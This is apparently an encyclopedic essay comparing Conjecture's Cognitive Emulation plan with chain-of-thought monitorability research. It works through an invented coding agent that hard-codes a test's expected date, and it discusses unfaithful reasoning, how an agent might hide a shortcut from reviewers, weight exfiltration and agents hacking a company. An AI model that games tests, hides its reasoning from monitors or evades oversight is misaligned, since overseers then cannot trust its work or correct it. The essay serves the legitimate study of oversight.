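# Cognitive emulation and chain-of-thought monitorability compared

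## What does it mean to inspect an AI system's reasoning?

Cognitive emulation and chain-of-thought monitorability are two proposals for keeping the reasoning of artificial intelligence (AI) systems open to human inspection. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set out the AI company Conjecture's plan to build systems only out of emulations of human thought processes, so that a machine would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture wanted to minimize what it called Magic, computation that works without anyone knowing how, and hoped people could then predict and bound what such a system can do.

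In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to look after the chain of thought (CoT), the text that reasoning models already write for themselves before they act or answer. The researchers, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other bodies, wanted automated monitors to read that text for signs of misbehaviour. They also wanted developers to consider how monitorable it is when they train and release models.

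The 2025 request may be a narrower successor to Conjecture's, for the same kind of understanding over a smaller area, or it may be a request for something different in kind. Which it is depends on what a person can learn from reading a chain of thought, and that depends on how the model that writes it works.

### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute which one is likely to come next. The computation runs through a neural network, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as layers of interconnected nodes. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, which stays fixed after training. The numbers the nodes take on for a particular text are called activations. One run from the first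 layer to the last is called a forward pass and yields one new token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again.

Developers first pretrain the network for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples, including a great deal of human writing. When the network predicts wrongly, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Engineers don't write the rules that result, which is why people call these systems black boxes. Pretraining on human text also gives the models what Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior", a tendency to use words in their reasoning much as people do.

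Models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model that answers at once offers a sugar cube. A reasoning model goes through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and picks the coffee beans.

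The written steps in a chain of thought are part of the model's computation, because each new token becomes input to every later forward pass. Most leading models are transformers, in which a single pass moves information upward through a fixed number of layers. Korbak and colleagues point out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as a token in the text. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. This argument doesn't apply to designs that carry activations back without writing tokens. It also doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the tokens, which depends on the model keeping the tendency to write in ordinary language that it learned in pretraining.

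After pretraining, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In an invented example, a library's program calculates the due date of a loan, fourteen days after borrowing. The program treats every February as 28 days long, so it fails a test by returning 6 March instead of 5 March for a loan made on 20 February 2024. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can read, edit and run files, is told to make the program pass its tests. It can fix the calendar calculation, or it can add a line that returns 5 March 2024 whenever the loan date is 20 February 2024. The added line satisfies the test but leaves the error in place for 2028.

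Similar shortcuts occur in real software tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists "visible-test overfitting", in which code branches on sample inputs or expected strings, as a form of reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the final result and does not grade the reasoning that led to it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, describes a nearly pure case. A model named R1-Zero had to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. It earned reward for keeping to that format and for a correct answer, which for code meant passing a set of test cases. For each question the algorithm drew 16 outputs and scored each one against the rest of its group:

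advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the library's coding agent makes 16 attempts under this rule. Four pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If three of the four passing attempts repaired the calendar and one merely returned the expected date, all four still get the same advantage, and the algorithm makes each of their outputs more likely, including the reasoning.

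R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

Process supervision grades the reasoning itself. A grader could reward the coding agent for checking whether 2024 is a leap year and penalise it for writing that it will return the expected date. Korbak and colleagues use the term broadly, for any direct shaping of the reasoning, including rewards for brevity or an inoffensive style. By that definition, the model DeepSeek eventually released, R1, combined process supervision with outcome-based training. Its developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance, and their safety grader scored the reasoning along with the answer. A published model may therefore not be an example of outcome-based training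 alone.

### Behaviour, written reasoning and internal computation

Someone overseeing the library's coding agent could look at its behaviour, at its written reasoning or at its internal computation.

An agent's behaviour consists of the commands it runs, the code it leaves behind and the test results. Anyone who opened the file would see the shortcut in a one-line change, but they might miss it in a change of several thousand lines, and the passing tests would not reveal it. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, uses two sets of tests to detect this kind of gaming. The agent can see the first set, which checks individual features, but not the second, which checks realistic combinations of them. The score on the visible tests minus the score on the hidden ones measures how far the agent has gamed the tests it could see. For the library program, a single hidden test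 with a loan date of 20 February 2028 would expose the shortcut, but only if somebody thought to write it.

Researchers might have had only an AI system's behaviour to inspect. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the position paper, Korbak (2025) recalled that a decade earlier researchers expected AI agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, where no one could see their goals or plans. He said it was luck that agents came to reason in natural language.

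A model's written reasoning might contain a sentence such as "The leap-year logic is spread over several files, so returning the expected date is quicker." The finished code and test result might not show this shortcut as plainly. But an overseer may not see the raw reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the raw trace, the summary that a provider may release in its place, and the explanation a user reads. A summary can omit hesitations and changes of course, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, so evidence about raw chains of thought does not necessarily apply to the text in a chat window.

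A model's internal computation consists of its activations and the causal paths among them. To study it, Li and colleagues had an open model reread its own analyses of possible security flaws. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise from the activations whether an analysis contained certain steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes did well, but so did classifiers that saw only the text. The researchers then suppressed the component of the activations that one probe had picked out. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions instead (p = 0.051). This is some evidence that the component contributes to the verdict, but it falls far short of explaining how the model reached it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judged in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that methods for interpreting internal computation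 did not yet provide as much insight as chains of thought.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

A system is inspectable if a person can check how it reaches its conclusions, not only what it concludes. Conjecture wanted something close to this for the whole system, with any remaining Magic explicitly tracked. Work on chains of thought uses narrower terms, and a text can have one of the properties these terms describe without the others.

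Legibility means that a human reader can understand the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Reasoning that is confused, mistaken or uninformative about the answer can still score 4. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same output. Five reasoning models from 2025 averaged between 97% and almost 100% of the maximum legibility score on hard problems that they solved.

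Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reports the factors that produced the output. Emmons and colleagues note that nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process and compare it with the chain of thought. Researchers instead give a model a question too hard for it, together with a clue to the answer. If the model answers correctly, they infer that it used the clue. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a toy case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), where the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model fails to solve the problem, writes that a divine inspiration tells it the answer is 23, and gives 23. This explanation is legible, since any reader can follow it, but it is unfaithful because the number came from the clue.

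Researchers disagree about how much a chain of thought must include to count as faithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a text unfaithful merely because it leaves out a clue. They argue that turning a computation spread across a whole network into a line of prose loses detail, so an omission may show only that the account is incomplete. The objection seems right for a missing detail, but it doesn't apply to the divine inspiration explanation, which is a false account of where the answer came from.

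Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour from what it can read. The observer, or monitor, is a person or, more often, another language model that flags suspicious chains of thought. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives the set-up in symbols. A prompt X leads to a chain of thought Z; X and Z together lead to an output O; and the attribute of interest, Y, depends on X and O. For the coding agent, Y is whether the new code only satisfies the test. The chain of thought is evidence about Y and no part of its definition, so a monitor can predict Y well from a text that misdescribes the reasoning. If α stands for a monitor's success, the gain from reading the chain of thought is

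δ = α(prompt and chain of thought) − α(prompt alone)

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask for a more demanding comparison, with a monitor that sees the model's actions. If that monitor can already see the line returning 5 March 2024, the agent's reasoning adds little.

In a second toy case from METR, the model's written reasoning is unfaithful but still useful. Given the same clue, the model writes that it dreamed it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, which makes 16, and later wonders what 16 plus 7 is. The dream is made up, but the text contains the clue's arithmetic. Since that arithmetic has nothing to do with the original problem, a monitor has good reason to suspect an outside source.

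METR tested whether OpenAI's o3, acting as a monitor, could detect when three models had used a clue. The monitor saw the question, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those in which there was no clue. Using a clue is a mild stand-in for sabotage or deceit, and the results are for 2025 models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with its earlier models, according to Davies and Bearman.

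The result of an inspection also depends on who reads the reasoning. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models judge another model's security analyses. They gave the jury the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by one model, the jury chose the right label ("correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect") 42% of the time. Answering "correct" every time would have scored 53%. Across three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one that it missed, the model had claimed that null characters embedded in a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character.

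## What did cognitive emulation require of an AI's reasoning?

Conjecture wanted to restrict which kinds of system developers build, so that people could follow a system's reasoning because engineers had designed it that way. Its plan did not depend on a person reading whatever reasoning a model happened to write. Conjecture announced the plan in February 2023 in a short post, which it described as a signpost for a new research direction. It thought bounding a system's abilities would be far simpler than building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across most intellectual work, whose goals also reliably match people's. It withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build more powerful AI. It claimed no credit for the plan's components and acknowledged similar ideas at the research organisation Ought and elsewhere.

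### Emulating thought rather than brains

Conjecture wanted "logical" emulation, in which the finished system is itself understandable. Engineers could use neural networks, ordinary code or anything else, provided that the system's outputs and effects matched what a human mind would logically do and that it did not "leak". This differs from what the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em", a simulation of a physical human brain. If a scan accurately copies a trustworthy person, the em should act as that person would. People can trust it because they trust the copying, but they still won't understand it, since the copy is as much a black box as the brain.

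Programmers use a function that adds fourteen days to a date without reading its code, because they rely on a short description of what it does. That description is an abstraction, and it leaks when something inside the function affects the result in a way the description doesn't cover. The library's due-date program leaks because its answers depend on a hidden assumption that February always has 28 days.

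Conjecture used the programming language Rust as a model. Rust's compiler normally rejects code that might access memory wrongly. Programmers have to put some useful operations that the compiler can't check in blocks marked "unsafe", so when a memory fault turns up, an engineer knows which blocks to suspect. Conjecture wanted Magic to be marked in a similar way. It accepted that many useful functions would need some Magic, but asked engineers to keep track of where it was and why it was there.

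Rust's compiler rejects an unsafe operation that lacks the mark, so an engineer can tell that unmarked code which compiles contains no such operations. Conjecture described no tool that would reject unmarked Magic, so its plan relied on engineers to mark Magic correctly.

Conjecture also wanted to know the limits of a system's capabilities in advance. It gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a counterexample, because users were still finding new abilities and new ways for it to fail long after its release. Researchers can use power laws to predict how a model's average error falls as they add computing power, but not which abilities will appear. A developer could therefore go from a harmless system to a dangerous one without noticing. Conjecture hoped to keep its systems within the human range because people designed laws and institutions on the tacit assumption that everyone involved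 would have roughly human abilities.

When a CoEm failed, it was meant to fail as people do. Conjecture argued that people have long experience of how humans go wrong and have learned to keep much of the damage within acceptable limits. It did not think that humans are inherently safe, or that human thinking would hold up under extreme conditions such as a very long run of self-improvement.

A CoEm should also be retargetable, meaning that a user can set it to work on different goals. People show this flexibility when they put enormous effort into finishing a video game a second faster, or work hard at tasks someone else has chosen. Conjecture expected it to come naturally with human-like cognition, and thought that designers could mostly leave out emotions, values and desires. Leaving these out is in tension with one of Conjecture's footnotes, which lists emotional, cultural and self-preserving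 limits among the things that social institutions assume about people. The threat of prison, for instance, restrains people who fear prison. A CoEm without that fear would have human abilities but lack one of the limits that help human institutions cope with those abilities.

Conjecture offered a test for whether developers were building a CoEm or "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI". If CoEms replaced the humans in any scheme, the scheme should not break or behave very differently. At the library, for example, one programmer might write software changes while a colleague reviews them. If a CoEm replaced the programmer, the colleague's review should catch about as many faults as before.

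### Five guarantees, applied to the coding agent

The post ends with a list of properties that a finished CoEm should have. Rearranged by what an overseer could rely on, those properties and the footnotes behind them come to five guarantees:

1. Same reasons as a human: the system reaches its results by steps a person could take, for reasons a person could have.
2. No unaccounted computation: nothing in the background affects the result unless the design openly allows for it.
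3. Known location of what people do not understand: engineers have marked every piece of Magic and recorded why it is there.
4. A capability bound: people know before the system runs what it cannot do, and that limit lies within the human range.
5. Familiar failures: when the system goes wrong, it goes wrong in ways people recognise from other people.

Retargetability makes a CoEm more useful, but it doesn't help an overseer check how the system reached a particular result, so it is not on the list.

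Suppose engineers had built the library's coding agent to this standard, with separate components for reading the failed test, finding the code that calculates the date, comparing that code with the calendar and writing the correction. Under the first guarantee, the agent changes the length of February because it has worked out, as a programmer would, that 2024 is a leap year. Under the second, the expected answer, 5 March 2024, cannot get from the test into the new code by a hidden route. If the component that finds the faulty code is a language model, the third guarantee means that engineers have marked it as Magic, so a reviewer who sees a change in the wrong file knows to check that component first.

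From the capability bound, the library would know that the agent can edit a date calculation but cannot, for instance, break into the server that records the test results. The agent might still make mistakes, but they would be kinds that reviewers had seen before. For example, a programmer may remember that every fourth year is a leap year but forget that 2100 is an exception, and an experienced reviewer would think to test for that.

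An AI could meet these requirements and still take the shortcut. Human programmers on a deadline sometimes write a line to pass one test, for reasons that are easy to understand, and a good emulation of such a programmer might do the same. The benefit to the library is that the step where the agent chose the shortcut would be visible, and a reviewer would already know the trick.

The protection also depends on how much of the work happens outside the Magic. If a language model both finds the fault and writes the correction, the other components only pass text to it, and the mark required by the third guarantee covers almost the whole agent. Conjecture said that a CoEm must not contain so much Magic that people cannot bound its possible consequences and capabilities, but gave no way to measure when a system reaches that point.

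### What Conjecture built afterwards

By its own account, Conjecture had its first ideas for CoEm in late summer 2022, and it was not sure of the direction until about the end of 2023. It then declared itself "all in on CoEm". Its method was to break cognitive tasks into primitive building blocks, with the help of synthetic (computer-generated) data and finetuning. Finetuning is further training of an existing model, and it can itself put pressure on how a component reasons.

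Conjecture's product page *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes a more concrete design. Engineers would train models for specific, predictable tasks and use large language models sparingly. They would collect the results in libraries of "AI macros", reusable routines that each do a human-level task. A larger system, with a person in the loop, would build a new module whenever a task needed one. Users could read and edit the workflow. Conjecture rejected the usual practice of letting one training process shape everything from input to action, because the system's goals then come from a process nobody understands. The company expected that if cognitive emulation succeeded, the main danger would shift from systems having the wrong goals to people misusing them.

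On another page, Conjecture described itself as building its own large language models and building Cognitive Emulation on top of them. Such models are Magic by the 2023 post's definition. The design could keep each use of them small and visible, but it would still be built on the part that engineers understand least.

In December 2024, two of the company's founders published a longer plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024). They made CoEm the last of five phases and presented the whole programme as software engineering. They retold a former Oracle employee's story about the Oracle database, a program so tangled that engineers run millions of tests after changing a single line. Leahy and Alfour thought AI development was worse because engineers cannot test the parts of a neural network in isolation.

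The first two phases produced tools that people could try. Tactics is an online platform for programs that combine ordinary code with calls to a language model. CTAC, which Leahy and Alfour called an early proof of concept, is a programming language for writing them. One of their sample programs is a single line that requests a random fluffy mammal from a model. Anyone reading it can see where the program calls the model, much as a reader of Rust can see an "unsafe" block. This is a modest version of the third guarantee. It doesn't show why the model picked one mammal over another, so it contributes nothing to the first guarantee.

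For the third phase, Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 writes short programs called skills, which later skills can reuse. The network acts on the game only through these programs, which people can read. The founders thought that limiting the programs' complexity could keep a more general system of this kind manageable. They also noticed that Voyager's library decayed, acquiring skills like "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2" alongside sensible ones for crafting a chest or mining coal. A person can read any one of these skills and still lose track of what the whole collection can do, which is a problem for the capability bound. Leahy and Alfour said the key problem for this phase was making the library grow cleanly.

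The fourth phase concerned abilities that do not fit into short programs, such as a feel for style. Engineers would teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check how it had generalised and undo the lesson if the model had also learned something unwanted. Ideally they would start from an "Empty Language Model", trained on patterns without facts, but the company could not afford to make one. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress on this research but called it highly speculative.

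They offered mainly an example of the fifth phase, CoEm itself. Mathematicians pass on many proof techniques by word of mouth, and a milestone would be to distil such intuitions so that software could reuse them. An explanation of how to achieve human cognition in a machine would "have to wait for another day". The central part of the method was therefore still unpublished almost two years after the original post. Conjecture also does not appear to have published a measure of Magic, a demonstration of a capability bound or a system that passed the replacement test.

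Conjecture has probably stopped pursuing the programme. In March 2026 its chief executive, Connor Leahy, announced that the Conjecture project was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Conjecture's home page, *Redefining AI Safety*, still had the words "we are building Cognitive Emulation" in June 2026, but an old web page is weak evidence that the research continues.

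### Could anyone build it, and in time?

Many early readers objected that the post gave them little to evaluate. One commenter wrote that if people knew how to make human-like systems without Magic, little of the alignment problem would remain, and that the text read as a wish rather than a research agenda. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, three readers asked which building blocks Conjecture would use, what would count as an experiment and how it meant to minimize Magic, which seemed to them the central and least explained part of the proposal. Conjecture answered that it planned a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, and a later commenter asked whether it still did. Fear of helping competitors may be a good reason to keep a method secret, but the secrecy left outsiders with no evidence that a method existed. Tactics and CTAC later gave some examples, all from the early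 phases.

Another commenter expected a CoEm to be harder to build than AGI, arguing that researchers had tried something like it before deep learning and made no progress until they switched to Magic. Conjecture had conceded part of this in a footnote, noting that the chess program Deep Blue took a great deal of bespoke human work, while the later AlphaZero was stronger and in some sense simpler. Conjecture defended its own path as slower but much safer.

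Conjecture said that its approach was slower, which raises the question of whether it could compete. One commenter who liked the idea guessed that the project would take 10 to 15 years, and that conventional machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. Another pointed to the sequencing of the human genome, where a rival with a different technology started about seven years late and finished at roughly the same time. That rival caught up because its technology was faster, so the analogy does not help Conjecture's case much.

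Leahy and Alfour gave a better answer in 2024, when they wrote that their plan assumes society chooses not to go straight for artificial superintelligence. If it does, a CoEm doesn't have to win a race. But governments or developers would have to stop the race first, and nothing in the technical programme would make them do so.

Even with enough time, the replacement test might be impossible to pass. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* asks whether a system that writes in seconds what takes a person hours still has human-level capability. Human institutions depend on delays that nobody planned. A protest movement, for example, needs time to organise, which gives an authoritarian government time to suppress it. At the library, a colleague can review a programmer's five changes a day. An agent that produces five hundred would overwhelm the reviewer, even if a human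 could have written every change. Slowing the agent down would remove much of the benefit of having one. A capability bound would therefore have to cover speed and the number of copies as well as the difficulty of the tasks.

An understanding of the AI's reasoning would also have to cover how it learns. *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* describes a hypothetical neuroscience that fully understands the brain of a two-year-old. It could establish what the child can do now without predicting what the same person will be able to do at thirty. One of the three writers argued that humans and advanced AIs can both in principle carry out any computation, so what matters in practice is how quickly their errors decline with experience. The writer added that this rate may be equally hard to forecast whether or not people understand the system. The objection is weaker against a CoEm whose components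 stay fixed, but it applies fully to one that keeps adding skills to its own library, as Voyager does.

Another objection concerned the experience behind the fifth guarantee. Conjecture had written that people know a lot about building beneficial and safe systems within the human range. The commenter Wei Dai replied that people don't even know how to build a corporation whose leaders avoid a reckless race for AI. Someone else answered that food and medicine, at least, are much safer than in Victorian times. Both observations seem right. People know many of the ways human organisations fail, but some of those failures are still disastrous.

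### What if human reasoning is opaque too?

Conjecture wanted a machine to be good at chess for the same reasons a human is. A moderately strong player who commented on the post reported looking only a few moves ahead and finding most good moves through an intuition that no one can pass on in words. A program that played well for those reasons would contain the Magic that Conjecture hoped to minimize, since Conjecture admitted in a footnote that much human intuition currently counts as Magic.

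Experimental evidence supports the player's view. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

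Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. He was interested in one solution, which was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, apparently by accident. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but most did not mention the moving cord when he asked how they had thought of it. One of them, a psychology professor, described an image of monkeys swinging through trees. This explanation resembles the one in METR's toy example, where a language model made up a dream to account for arithmetic it had taken from a clue.

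According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own behavior by picking a cause that seems plausible. Observers who had only heard about an experiment tended to offer the same explanations as participants. Such explanations can be correct when the real cause is also an obvious one, but they carry no more authority than an outsider's guess. An engineer who built a CoEm from people's accounts of their own thinking would risk copying these guesses.

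Nick Chater goes further in *The Mind is Flat* (2018), arguing that the brain improvises thoughts and reasons from moment to moment, so there is no hidden store of beliefs and motives for introspection to miss. His evidence includes experiments in which people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and a researcher secretly hands them the other one. Most don't notice, and then explain a choice they never made. If Chater is right, there is no deeper layer of reasons behind these explanations for engineers to emulate. A commenter on the CoEm post cited his book as evidence that humans are hard to interpret, and concluded that designers should aim for something better than a human architecture from the start.

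Others replied that an emulation on a computer would be easier to study than a brain, because researchers could read every connection, wipe the emulation's memory and rerun the same situation thousands of times. They can already do these things with an open language model, but it remains a black box. This access is useful for experiments, but it does not provide the understanding that Conjecture had in mind.

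A better defence is that a CoEm need only copy the reasoning people can make explicit. Leahy and Alfour described a cognitive program as anything a person could write on a sheet of paper and expect an intern to do reasonably well. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, 1980) argued that people who think aloud while they work can accurately report the information they are attending to, even if they explain themselves badly afterwards. To find the due date of a two-week loan made on 20 February 2024, a librarian can check that the year is a leap year, count nine days to the end of the month and carry the remaining five into March. Engineers can write that method down, and an auditor can check each step.

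An intern, however, uses much judgement that is not written down, such as when deciding which file to open first or whether an odd instruction is a mistake. A language model could supply that judgement, but it would then come from Magic, and if a person supplied it, the system could not do the job alone. The fifth guarantee is also harder to defend on this reading, because people's experience of human failure comes mostly from people acting with intuitions and fears, and very little of it from people following written instructions to the letter. A machine built only from the explicit part of human reasoning would be easier to audit, but that experience would be a poorer guide to how it fails.

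## What does the case for monitorable chains of thought require?

Korbak and colleagues started from reasoning models that companies already sold, rather than asking anyone to build a new kind of machine. They argued that these models write down much of their reasoning because they cannot do long reasoning any other way. For a monitor to catch serious misbehaviour by reading this text, long reasoning must pass through written tokens, people must be able to understand them, and the misbehaviour must take enough reasoning to leave a trace. The monitor must also detect that trace, and researchers can find out whether it does only by testing the monitor.

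### Why a transformer has to write

Information only moves upward within a forward pass, so a transformer with 50 layers can carry out at most about 50 dependent steps in one pass. Looking up activations from earlier tokens gives the model more information but no additional dependent steps, because layer 30 can look up only what earlier passes had computed by layer 29. The model can continue past this limit by writing a token, which enters again at the bottom layer and gives the model another 50 steps to build on it.

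Li, Liu and colleagues proved a version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) for a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. By writing T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve, whereas answering at once limits it to problems that can be solved by a circuit whose depth stays fixed as the input grows.

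They trained transformers on several tasks, including repeated squaring. Starting from 3, each number is squared and divided by 101, and the remainder becomes the next number, which gives 3, 9, 81, 97, 16, 54. Researchers conjecture that, for suitable large divisors, there is no way to reach a later number without computing the ones before it. On this task and two others of the same kind, transformers that answered at once needed many layers or failed outright, while those that wrote intermediate steps succeeded with few. A single layer was enough for the simplest form of modular addition, whose parts a network can compute in parallel.

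*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that a chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what a model can compute, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds considerably more on sequential problems. For an input of 1,000 tokens, those lengths are roughly ten tokens and a thousand. A model that works through a long serial problem should therefore produce a lot of text for an overseer to read.

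All these results describe what happens as inputs grow. A fixed network must eventually run out of depth, but an overseer cannot use the theorems to work out when a particular model would have to start writing out its reasoning to plan something like a break-in. A deeper network can do more reasoning before it has to write anything. Some of the results also rest on well-known but unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

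### Why people can usually read what it writes

The mathematics treats tokens as symbols, regardless of what they mean to a person, so a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Li and colleagues mention in their introduction that even worked examples with mistaken reasoning steps improve models' performance, so some of the benefit of writing may not come from what the words mean.

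Korbak and colleagues rely on models' tendency to use words as people do, learned in pretraining, to keep the chain of thought readable. They also rely on outcome-based training not grading the chain of thought for how it looks. Such training shapes the text only through its contribution to a rewarded answer, much as it shapes activations, so the text may contain things that the model has been trained to keep out of its answers, including an intent to misbehave. They place less trust in the step-by-step text of older models, because developers trained everything those models wrote to look helpful and harmless.

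If a grader marks down the library's coding agent whenever its final message admits to a shortcut, the agent learns not to admit shortcuts there. The grading doesn't directly teach the agent to leave them out of its reasoning, but it may still have that effect somewhat, because the same weights produce both texts.

Korbak and colleagues combine the two claims in the "externalized reasoning property". On sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought". The first claim is based on the architecture, which forces the model to write, but the second is based on how models happened to write in 2025.

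The coverage scores of Emmons and colleagues bear on the second half. On the hard problems that their five reasoning models solved, average coverage ranged from about 95% to 99% of the maximum. A language model did the scoring. To check it, the researchers damaged good chains of thought, for instance by deleting an important step or rewriting the text in an invented language, and the relevant score fell each time.

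The exceptions matter more for safety than the averages. GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a final solution that its reasoning never mentioned, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes left out most of the calculations. Those answers were correct, so the models must have recalled them, guessed them or worked them out in activations. Even full coverage shows only that a person could get from the problem to the answer by following the text, not that the model did.

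### Needing to write and tending to write

The argument about depth applies only when a model needs to think in writing. Models also tend to write down things they could have worked out silently, which Korbak and colleagues treat as a separate, less robust reason why monitoring works.

The library's coding agent does not need a chain of thought to return 5 March 2024, because the expected date is in the test and copying it takes almost no reasoning. If the agent writes that returning the expected date is quicker, a monitor can catch it, but only because the agent tends to comment on what it is doing. To get the shortcut past a careful review, the agent would have much more to work out. It might have to learn what the reviewer checks, choose a place for the line among several thousand others, write a second test that appears to cover leap years, and keep its explanation consistent with all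 of this. That planning would probably take more sequential steps than the network's depth allows, so the agent would have to write some of them down.

An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence when the agent could have misbehaved without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring of this kind can create a false sense of safety. They also concede that nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their tendency to do so. Their examples include models that wrote "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". No calculation seems to depend on writing any of these statements, so they look to me like examples of tendency rather than need.

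The distinction would matter less if every serious harm took long planning. Korbak and colleagues thought that many of the worst risks, such as a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer, would probably require it, but they left the question open. As people trust AI systems with more important work, an act that takes little thought can do more damage. An agent with full access to the library's loan records could delete them with one command.

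In 2025 they also judged that AI systems were unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. That judgement is now out of date, because in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman call this arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents. OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. This claim is the company's own and untested, but it fits the view that a complicated attack leaves written traces, though these help only if the monitor is running.

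### The requests to developers

Korbak and colleagues asked the developers of the most capable models to do three things:

1. Develop evaluations of monitorability, and converge on standard ones.
2. Publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release, along with the methods and their limitations.
3. Take the scores into account when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

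They illustrated the last request, to weigh monitorability against other considerations, with examples. A developer that adopts an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought could record its reasons in the system card. A developer that sees monitorability fall during training could go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. But if process supervision made a model's goals much safer and reduced monitorability only slightly, a developer might reasonably accept the reduction.

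They declined to recommend that companies show raw chains of thought to users. Users might report problems, but companies would then have legal and reputational reasons to train the reasoning to look safe, which could make it useless for monitoring. They also did not name a score at which monitoring becomes good enough to rely on. Accuracy alone does not determine this, since even a monitor that raises many false alarms can be useful if the developer can easily have the model try again. They did not promise that monitoring would work on later models that have information about it, and they recommended it only as an addition to other safety research.

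In January 2026 a Frontier Model Forum brief turned much of this into four industry norms. Developers should publish monitorability evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. "All else equal", they should also prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need written tokens for serial reasoning. The brief does not recommend disclosing chains of thought publicly, citing the pressure to sanitise them. Its example of a sacrifice is a developer giving up a slight gain in capability because the change would make the reasoning much harder to read. That choice is easy, but the brief gives no guidance for a large gain that makes the reasoning moderately harder to read, which competing companies are more likely to disagree about.

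Developers have met the request to publish better than the request to decide differently. When Davies and Bearman audited the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026, they looked for five indicators:

- outside access to raw chains of thought and details of the architecture
- legibility
- faithfulness
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much the chain of thought helps compared with watching actions alone

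Each of the five indicators had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first to include the last of them as part of a standard release. The companies use different tasks and definitions, so outsiders can hardly compare their models.

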